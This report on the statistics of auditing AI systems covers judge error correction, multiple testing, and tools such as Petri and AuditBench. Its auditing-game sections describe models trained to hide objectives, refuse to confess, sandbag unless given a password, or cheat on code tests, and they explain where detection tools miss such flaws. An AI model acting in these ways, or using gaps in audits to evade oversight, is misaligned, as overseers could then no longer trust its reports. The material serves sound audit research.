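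The correction can be large. Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the unclustered error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, so an auditor can't guess the size of the correction just from knowing that questions come in groups. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, makes the calculation easy to run. It also includes paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests, and according to its documentation, every method in it is decades old.

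Running each prompt several times is still useful, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models under 20 settings (four temperatures combined with five random seeds). Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the runs. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the overall result of many runs 92.5% of the time. Some of the changes came from the automated judge that assigned the labels. Changes on individual prompts can cancel out in an average, but they matter more when one harmful answer is enough to fail an audit.

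Repeating each question averages out the randomness in the answers, but not the randomness in which questions were chosen. In an example Miller gives, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. The auditor should average the answers to each question first and then calculate the standard error across questions.

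When an auditor compares two models, Miller recommends giving them the same questions and analysing the difference in scores on each one. This removes much of the variation caused by the choice of questions, because a hard question lowers both models' scores. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

### Wording and settings

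A prompt's wording can affect every trial in the same direction, so running more trials doesn't average out its effect. Clustering by wording doesn't help either, because an audit that uses one wording has only one cluster.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a judge's instructions can change a result. Six models each responded once to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same responses as harmful or safe under 12 sets of instructions that defined harm the same way but were worded differently. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The usual 95% interval for 400 requests is only about three to five percentage points either way, so a reader who saw one result and its interval could not tell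 how much the wording mattered.

If a regulator had set a limit of 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed with three of the 12 wordings and failed with the other nine. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate. Larger differences between models were more consistent across wordings. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe with every wording, while the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording.

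Test settings can also reverse a comparison between models. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three small open models, Qwen, Mistral and Yi, on five benchmarks. They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, using only values that other researchers use. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order depending on these choices. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, the 48 combinations of settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models. The more conventional settings alone produced five.

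Li and colleagues counted any reversal, however small, on about 300 questions per benchmark, so some reversals may reflect trivial differences. Their comparison of three popular evaluation packages is harder to dismiss. They ran Qwen through each package with the same nominal settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages scored answers differently, even though the tests had the same names.

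Conclusions about the direction of an effect may be more robust than exact scores. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested this with a question about whom to save in an emergency. GPT-5.2 chose the young 57% of the time when the user stated no preference. Depending on the wording, this rose to between 79% and 94% when the user preferred to save the young, and to between 63% and 78% even when the user preferred to save the old. The size of the effect varied, but the model moved towards the young under the original wording and all ten variants.

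An auditor can address some of this by running several reasonable wordings and settings and reporting the whole range. But no interval accounts for plain mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe one of their own. Their software counted the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer on CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotyping. Mistral scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness but meant that it had preferred the stereotype almost every time. More data would only have made them more confident in the wrong conclusion. They found other faults by inspecting the scores behind individual answers, including one they had introduced while fixing an earlier bug.

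### Many groups and many attempts

An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some alarming results by chance. If a tool treats everyone equally and she runs 23 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. The city's worked example has 23 impact ratios, but they aren't independent because its groups overlap, so the exact figure would differ.

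The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even for overlapping groups. But it also widens the intervals, which makes real violations harder to detect. For 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the interval would grow from 0.59–1.09 to 0.49–1.30.

The number of groups can also grow quickly as attributes are combined. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) combine three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities to get 2,592 groups. Many of these would contain only a few people, or none.

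*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method for checking many groups together. It uses the bootstrap, in which the auditor repeatedly draws random samples from her own data, with replacement, to see how much the results vary. In each sample, she records the largest error across all the groups, after adjusting for group size. She then finds the value that this largest error exceeds in only 5% of samples and uses it to set margins that hold for every group at once. Because the bootstrap preserves the overlaps between groups, she doesn't have to assume they are independent.

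Cherian and Candès use such margins to certify that a model performs adequately for particular groups. To flag problems, they use a looser standard, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. Using ProPublica's COMPAS data on 6,781 people, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate seemed to be more than five percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. If an audit like this flags 20 groups, about two of the flags could be false, and the auditor doesn't know which. That may be good enough for deciding where to investigate, but it is weaker support for a penalty over one group. A group may also go unflagged because it is too small for the method to detect a problem.

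These corrections work only if the auditor counts every attempt. Suppose a hiring tool's true ratio is 0.75, and the employer has five quarters of records with 100 men and 100 women in each. A single quarter has about a 35% chance of showing a ratio of at least 0.8. If the employer can pick the best of the five, the chance rises to 88%. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, New York's rules let an employer leave out certain periods as long as it discloses this. A developer can select among wordings in the same way. If it tried all 12 of Zhang's versions and published only the lowest result, it would report 13.3% for DeepSeek V3, about half the median of 26%.

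Huang and Hooker want auditors to choose the metric, threshold, sample and statistical method before they look at any results, and to store the complete data with a digital fingerprint so that others can detect later changes. These steps prevent much selective reporting, but a company can still run the audit privately first and invite an auditor only after it knows the result.

### The burden of proof

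A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the evidence against it is strong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If it is "no violation", the auditor has to prove a violation, and a lack of data helps the company. Suppose a hiring tool advanced six of 20 women and ten of 20 men. The ratio of their selection rates would be 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 1.34. Because that interval includes 1, the auditor couldn't reject the hypothesis of equal selection rates, and the employer would have little reason to provide more records.

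Failing to find a violation also doesn't prove compliance. New York's rules call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify a null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, a significant result is evidence of a violation. An employer with a compliant tool could then collect data for years and never get a significant result, except as a false alarm.

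Himmelreich and colleagues call the two possible starting points the optimist's and the pessimist's. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for every group, and it is right for 60% of a sample from one group. With 25 people, the upper limit of the optimist's interval is about 76%, so the model passes, but with 1,000 people the limit is below 63%, and the model fails. A company whose model performs poorly for a minority may therefore prefer not to collect more data about that group. When Himmelreich and colleagues simulated data collection with standard datasets, the optimist's score mostly went up as the data grew. But they also trained the models on the extra data, which tended to make them more accurate, so the incentive to avoid collecting data remains for a model that is no longer being trained.

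Reversing the presumption means that the company has to show that any difference is acceptably small. Huang and Hooker do this with equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine works like the original. They turn the four-fifths threshold into a band from 0.8 to 1.25, or ±0.223 on the log scale. A system passes if its 90% interval lies entirely inside the band and fails if the interval lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information". The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the band, with a 5% error rate each. Applied to hypothetical hiring tools, the two approaches can give very different results:

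| Women advanced | Men advanced | Ratio | 90% interval | If the auditor must prove a difference | If the employer must prove the ratio is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.31 to 1.17 | No difference shown | Insufficient information |
| 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 1.04 | No difference shown | Insufficient information |
| 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 | Difference shown | Pass |
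| 3,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.62 | Difference shown | Fail |

The third row shows that the reversal can also help companies. With enough data, a test for any difference will detect even a trivial one, whereas an equivalence test checks whether the difference is small enough to accept. In the first two rows, the employer now has a reason to provide more data.

A fair tool can fail to pass an audit because too few people applied. If a tool advances half of the men and half of the women, the employer needs about 340 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of passing. A small firm may never have that many, and almost no employer will have that many for every combination of sex and race. Huang and Hooker say that a verdict of insufficient information should lead to more data collection or to a procedure agreed in advance. The regulator still has to decide whether the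 company may use its system in the meantime.

The same reasoning applies when a developer claims that a change, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, has made no difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out a rule that labels such a claim "underpowered" if the developer used too few questions to show that accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, or by less than the developer's own margin. An underpowered claim may still be true. If the original and compressed models differ in correctness on 10% of questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses, the developer would need roughly 2,100 questions for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy changed by less than two points.

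A regulator can use different presumptions at different stages. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes one test for formally declaring a violation and more sensitive ones for early warnings. The first limits the chance of a false accusation to a chosen level, such as 5%, even if the true disparity is exactly at the acceptable limit. The others produce more false alarms near that limit but miss fewer violations. An auditor could use a sensitive test to decide where to look and the strict test before naming a violator. The strict test should use new data, because the groups flagged by the sensitive test may have looked worst partly by chance.

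An auditor can also test both presumptions in one audit. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), an auditor searches for groups on which a model performs below a set standard. One null hypothesis is that no such group exists, and the other is that, from some point on, her search keeps finding them. The two can't both be true, so she can test each with a 5% error rate and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. But rejecting the second hypothesis shows only that her search did not keep finding such groups, and a poor search may have missed one.

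## How audit tools are themselves tested

The intervals in the previous section account for chance but not for labelling errors. In many audits of language models, a second model labels the trials, and a third may write the tests. An auditor should therefore measure how often her tool is wrong before relying on it.

### Inside an automated audit

Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic launched in October 2025, automates nearly all of a behavioural test. According to Anthropic, a researcher writes a "seed", a short plain-language instruction about what to test. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario and talks to the target, the model under test. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it.

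One of Petri's built-in seeds tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) towards a user in a manic episode. From a single paragraph, the auditor model invents the user, writes the target's system prompt and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor model can rewind the conversation and try something else. Anthropic has since handed Petri to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, so that people will see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, in which the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score.

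Errors can enter at every step, beginning with the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". If a researcher added more seeds about deception, a model's average deception score could rise even though the model hadn't changed. Researchers can also overstate the precision of their results by treating related scores as independent. Anthropic ran each model on 181 seeds with two auditor models and had three judges score every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per model, but these all come from the same 181 seeds.

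The auditor model may fail to set up a coherent scenario, or may repeat itself without making progress. It also makes up different user replies and surrounding data each time, so repeated runs of the same scenario are hard to compare, as *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out. An optional filter checks whether the auditor model's messages are realistic, but according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor model does this check itself unless the user picks a separate model.

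The target model may recognise the test or misread the situation. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made the temptations in its scenarios less obvious, and several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the temptations, so a better score didn't always mean better behaviour. In tests at Petri's launch, some models also tried to report a company for harmless acts such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were following a familiar story more than weighing the harm.

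Finally, the judge may misread the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* says judges are "not perfectly calibrated" and advises users to compare runs scored with the same rubric instead of relying on absolute scores. It also tells them to look first at the dimensions that rate the audit itself, such as whether the auditor model failed. This is sensible, but the same judge produces those ratings and may get them wrong too. A user can get a second opinion without rerunning the audit by having another judge rescore the saved transcripts.

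### The arithmetic of judge errors

To calculate a failure rate, an auditor must first turn the judge's scores into yes-or-no labels, for instance by counting every transcript that scores 7 or more as a failure. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable transcripts that it flags. Both depend on where the auditor sets the cutoff.

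Suppose that 1% of 10,000 transcripts are real failures, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%:

| | Real failures | Acceptable transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool reports a failure rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and only 31% of its flags (90 of 288) are real failures. The judge is fairly accurate, but acceptable transcripts outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them accounts for most of the flags.

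If the auditor knows both error rates, she can correct the total. The observed rate is made up of correct and false flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here, the corrected rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for AI failure rates. The correction adjusts the overall rate but doesn't show which 90 of the 288 flags are actual failures.

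### What the correction assumes

The judge has to be better than chance, meaning that it flags real failures at a higher rate than acceptable transcripts. If the two rates are close, the correction requires dividing by a number near zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it then becomes unstable.

The judge's error rates must also hold for the transcripts the auditor is checking. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time, and the auditor corrects both results using the 2% false positive rate. But the judge wrongly flags 1% of the first model's acceptable answers and 3% of the second's, perhaps because the second discusses dangerous topics more openly. In total, it flags 1.89% of the first model's answers and 3.87% of the second's. After the correction, the first model's estimated failure rate is slightly below zero and the second's is 2.1%, although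 both actually fail 1% of the time. Rewording the judge's instructions, as Zhang did, can also change its error rates, so the auditor would need to recalibrate it.

To estimate the judge's error rates, the auditor needs a calibration set of transcripts labelled by both people and the judge. This set doesn't need the same share of failures as the audit, because she calculates one error rate among the failures and the other among the non-failures. She can therefore include many more failures than she would normally see. But they should be of the same kinds as the failures in the audit, and the human labels have to be right.

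A calibration set has sampling error of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add it to the usual uncertainty. Written for failures, their variance formula is

SE² = [p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² × f(1−f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1−s)/m₁] / (s−f)²

Here p is the observed rate in n transcripts, θ is the corrected rate, f is the false positive rate and s is the sensitivity. The calibration set contains m₀ acceptable transcripts and m₁ failures. If the auditor has 200 of each, the 95% interval around her 1% estimate runs from 0 to about 3%, even though she audited 10,000 transcripts. About 97% of the variance comes from the false positive rate, which she estimated from only four mistakes. With 2,000 acceptable transcripts in the calibration set, the interval shrinks to between 0.2% and 1.8%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot set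 first to decide which category needs more labels.

Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between models. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above 75%. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so the gap falls from 40 points to 24. Comparing models under one rubric, as Meridian Labs advises, can therefore rank them correctly but understate the gaps between them.

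A judge that misses most failures is harder to correct for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions. It caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. If every failure had a 20% chance of being caught, 1,000 conversations without a flag would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, five times the usual bound of 0.3%. But one in five was the share of defect patterns caught, not of individual failures. The judge may have been unable to catch some kinds of defect, in which case the lack of flags puts no limit on how common those defects are.

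Having people read every flagged transcript removes the false alarms. In the example, they would read 288 transcripts and find the 90 real failures. Finding the ten missed failures is much harder, because they are among the 9,712 unflagged transcripts. If the readers also checked 500 of those at random, they would have about a 60% chance of finding none. If they found none, the failure rate among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 58 missed failures and a sensitivity of only 61%. To measure sensitivity well, auditors need a set of known failures.

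### Flaws that researchers plant on purpose

One way to test audit tools is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

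People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested three. An investigator agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but pooling the findings of many copies run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a search engine for the model's training data were key to winning. A second agent built tests for a stated behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent, for red-teaming, discovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

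The researchers had also used the Marks game to develop the investigator agent, so the 13% and 42% figures may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. The game has only one hidden objective, so it can't show which tools work in general.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The team planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. They report that the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of test prompts before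 this step, and in about 2% after the more effective method.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt. At the end of each run, it gave up to ten guesses, and an automated judge counted the run as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
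|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the target continues raw text outside the chat format), with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the target writes the user's next message), with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the agent writes the start of the target's answer), with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts from the default seeds | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (changing the target's internal state to make it more honest) | 22.3% |

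The helper model accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than ordinary chat. None of the five tools that gave the agent white-box access to the target's internals performed as well as the three best black-box tools. The AuditBench agent had no access to training data, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Marks game. Access to the target's internals did help with some models. In one set of runs, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone, and in eight of 16 when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model.

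How the models were trained affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on other models.

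Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce good evidence that the agent doesn't use. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without the helper, it never tried the tool. Honesty steering made some models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the target themselves about a third as often as the others did, and half of them pursued ideas from Petri such as self-preservation. This was partly because Petri didn't suit the task well, since most of its default seeds are about sabotage. An auditor should therefore test the whole procedure, including the person or agent who reads the tool's output.

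### False alarms in auditing games

AuditBench measures sensitivity but provides little information about false positives, because all 56 models have a planted flaw and the scoring does not penalize an agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An auditor who reported ten suspected flaws in every model would be of little use to a regulator. The original model also had quirks, so some guesses scored as wrong may have been real problems that nobody planted.

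*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also includes clean models. Sandbagging is deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The team that prepared the game trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and submitted them together with three normal models. The auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to do this.

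With three clean models, an auditor can notice that a method raises false alarms but can't estimate how often. Even if the method cleared all three, its false positive rate could be as high as 63%, by the same calculation that bounds the rate of rare failures. A game that also measured false positives properly would need dozens of clean models, preferably ones that had gone through similar training without acquiring the flaw.

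### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A detection rate from planted flaws is useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to find. There is good evidence that some planted flaws are too easy to find. To plant a flaw, researchers usually train a model further on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with their originals and found that differences in internal activity revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models processed unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many goals and kinds of data, so its traces would be weaker and more spread out.

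Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The training had made the models worse at conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. Wang and colleagues recovered much of what the models had lost by planting the same rules with a different training method. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's half-formed predictions from its middle layers, became better at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most general ability.

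They found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), where researchers had planted harmless quirks using several training methods. The logit lens tended to reveal a quirk better in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (correlation 0.76). Nineteen small models with three quirks between them are limited evidence, and a correlation doesn't show that damage to a model made its quirk harder to detect. But testing the same tool on two models can give different results even when both show the same flaw equally often.

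Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to check three things before using a model to test audit tools: that it has the flaw, that it has kept its other abilities, and that its outputs and internal activity still look natural. They list only the first check as reported for both the Marks game and AuditBench. This is a little unfair to AuditBench, whose developers also checked whether the models still followed instructions. As a remedy, the study of narrow training recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data could itself do damage. They prefer to average the flawed model's weights with the original's, which weakens the flaw but keeps the rest of the model closer to normal.

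Because the errors go in both directions, an auditor can't treat a planted-flaw result as a best case or a worst case for natural flaws. It is safer to use models trained with several methods and report each result separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Findings in real models help too. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, so it can detect natural quirks, but nobody knows how many it missed.

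### Five ways a validity audit can fail

Ordinary software bugs can be as damaging as a poor judge. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li and colleagues looked at audits that test whether a benchmark is valid by editing its questions. If the auditor only changes the formatting or rephrases a question, the score should stay about the same. If she changes the thing the benchmark is about, the score should respond in the way the benchmark's design predicts. The researchers ran such an audit on two models and five safety benchmarks, and recorded what went wrong in their own work:

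| Failure | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that never reach the model | On two benchmarks, a formatting edit changed nothing in the text that the scoring software used, so the score looked perfectly stable | Compare the exact text the scorer uses before and after each edit |
| Faulty extraction of answers | A program could read only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong | Compare the probabilities the model gives to each option, or report how many answers were readable |
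| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's rules | The correct answers always came first in the list, and one model scored a perfect 1.000 | Use the benchmark's own scoring method, and shuffle the options |
| Broken pairing | The software resampled original and edited questions separately when it calculated the uncertainty | Keep each question together with its edited versions |
| Misreading what a change means | One model's answers on BBQ didn't change at all when the people's demographic groups did | State in advance whether a good model's answers should change |

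An edit that reverses the truth of a TruthfulQA question should change a model's answer, but swapping the demographic groups in a question from the bias test BBQ should not. A model that never changes its answer on BBQ may therefore be fair. But the model in the last failure was right on only 34% of questions with three options, about what guessing would give, so it may just have been bad at the test. Even a better scoring method could not show which explanation is correct.

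The evidence for the five failures is uneven. Li and colleagues support the point about broken pairing mainly with an argument, not a direct before-and-after comparison. They present their findings as a single case study and don't claim that the list is complete. Their most useful example may be a bug they introduced while fixing another. To score ToxiGen, a test for recognising toxic text, the software looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the software gave every such question the same default label. Formatting and rephrasing then appeared to have exactly zero effect, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model was robust to them.

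Li and colleagues applied six checks to all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three combinations didn't suit the method, three relied on unvalidated scoring, two failed a numerical check, and two passed every check that was in place. None could count as confirmed, because two of the six checks were still only proposals. These results aren't evidence for or against the benchmarks themselves. But by reporting why each result fell short, instead of only calling it "inconclusive", the researchers showed what would need to be fixed.

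### What a tool's calibration record should contain

Anyone who publishes an audit result should publish a calibration record for the tool. Combining the lessons above, it would include:

- The exact version of the judge and of any auditor model, with their instructions, settings and cutoff scores.
- Where the calibration examples came from, who labelled them, and how often the labellers disagreed.
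- Sensitivity and false positive rate as counts, broken down by kind of failure and by target model where the numbers allow.
- How many outputs the tool failed to produce or nobody could read, and how the auditor counted them.
- Results on planted flaws and on clean models, with the access the auditors had, the number of guesses they could make and the way the flaws were planted.
- A history of the bugs found, including the wrong result each one produced, how much the result changed after the repair, and whether the repair itself caused a new bug.
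- The changes that would make a new calibration necessary.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a good example of part of such a record. The study used an automated judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It reports that the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, and it carries the uncertainty in both figures through to its results. It also states that the judge was never tested on pairs of comments that both came from humans, and that the error rates were assumed to be the same for those pairs. Because the study reports counts, a reader can work out that three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. An error rate in that range may be acceptable for comparing reviewers, but it would make the judge useless for measuring a failure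 that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

An auditor should also be willing to withhold a score. Kong and Cao (2026), in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, used AI models to judge how repetitive websites were, and set the conditions for releasing scores before seeing any output. Unreadable outputs counted as failures, and a model couldn't pass by giving every page the same answer. Two small models gave repeatable outputs but failed other checks, so the researchers released no scores from either. They kept the raw outputs, which let others see why each model failed.

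Records also need to be kept up to date, because a calibration from two years ago may describe a judge that no longer exists. In Solanke's catalogue, 137 of 195 safety benchmarks have GitHub repositories that Solanke classes as stale.

### Does checking the checkers ever end?

Any tool used to check an automated judge also needs checking. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated judge to decide whether their agent had found the planted flaw, and Wang and colleagues used one to decide whether a model's internal activity looked natural. An error in either judge could distort the results that other auditors use to choose their tools.

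In practice, a chain of checks on an audit tool can end with a check much simpler than the tool itself. Comparing two pieces of text can show whether an edit reached the model. In a planted-flaw test, the researchers know the answer because they planted the flaw. A person can read 300 of 10,000 transcripts and compare her labels with the judge's. These checks can fail too, but other people can repeat them without trusting the tool.

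Extra checkers help less if they share the same weaknesses, as three AI judges built on the same model probably would. An auditor with a limited budget would usually do better to have people label more transcripts than to add another similar judge.

She can also stop labeling when the remaining error couldn't change the decision. If the corrected failure rate lies between 0.2% and 1.8% and a regulator's limit is 5%, the model passes anywhere in that range, so she doesn't need a slightly better estimate of the judge's sensitivity. If the limit is 1%, she needs more labels to tell whether the model passes.

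Even careful human labellers sometimes disagree about the same transcript, for example on whether the model was kind or sycophantic. More calibration can measure that disagreement but can't settle it. The auditor has to go back to the definition she wrote at the start, and if it doesn't cover the case, the people with authority over the criteria have to decide.

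## What a clean test record does and does not show

Suppose an auditor has calibrated her automated judge well and finds no failures in 1,000 independent conversations with a bank's customer-service chatbot. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 0.3%. But this bound applies to her test conditions, and readers of her report want to know how the chatbot treats customers.

Her conclusion about customers can be wrong for three reasons. Customers may use the chatbot in ways her test didn't cover. The bank or the model may have adapted to the test, so the chatbot behaves better there than elsewhere. Or she may want to make a claim that good behaviour can't prove, for instance that the model has no hidden objective. Running another 1,000 conversations of the same kind would not fix any of these problems.

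### When use differs from the test

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones. If 2% of the test conversations are long, the auditor will measure a failure rate of about 0.2%. If 30% of customers' conversations are long, the same chatbot's failure rate in use is about 1.6%, eight times as high.

If the tests contain a different mix of conversations from real use, an auditor who knows the real mix can correct for the difference. She multiplies the failure rate for each kind of conversation by that kind's share of real use, and adds up the results. She can't do this for kinds of conversation she never tested, and the real mix may change after the audit.

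Finding out whether test results hold in use requires comparing them with what happens after release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report found that testing before release had become sophisticated, but monitoring after release remained underdeveloped and lacked validated methods and even common terms. There is therefore little evidence on how well the tests predict behaviour in use.

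### Metrics as targets

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of adaptation. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same good result. Measuring emissions on ordinary roads would have been more informative, because the software would have had no test to detect.

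A metric can also stop working without anyone cheating. Gasser and colleagues call it a "measurement trap" when a measure becomes a target and so stops being a good measure, an idea they trace to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data, so a high score on them could reflect ability, familiarity with the questions, or both. A developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score has a milder form of the same problem.

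A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so the essay goes too far when it says that AI models learn from an evaluation while it is going on. The adaptation happens later, when developers use the results, or similar tests, to train or choose the next version. An auditor can ask the developer whether it did this, but may learn little from the answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

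Gasser and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Under "reflexive oversight", engineers, independent researchers and affected users regularly review whether a metric still serves its purpose. The essay compares this with American guidance on medical devices that use AI, under which companies must set out in advance how they will change a device and validate the changes.
- "Metrics pluralism" means reporting several measures that constrain one another instead of one combined score. For hiring software, these might be accuracy, equal selection rates and stable results across different sets of applicants.
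- Overseers should study why metrics decay. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading systems whose scores bunch together, and benchmark gains that bring no improvement in real use.
- Every major evaluation framework should have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless somebody shows that it still works.

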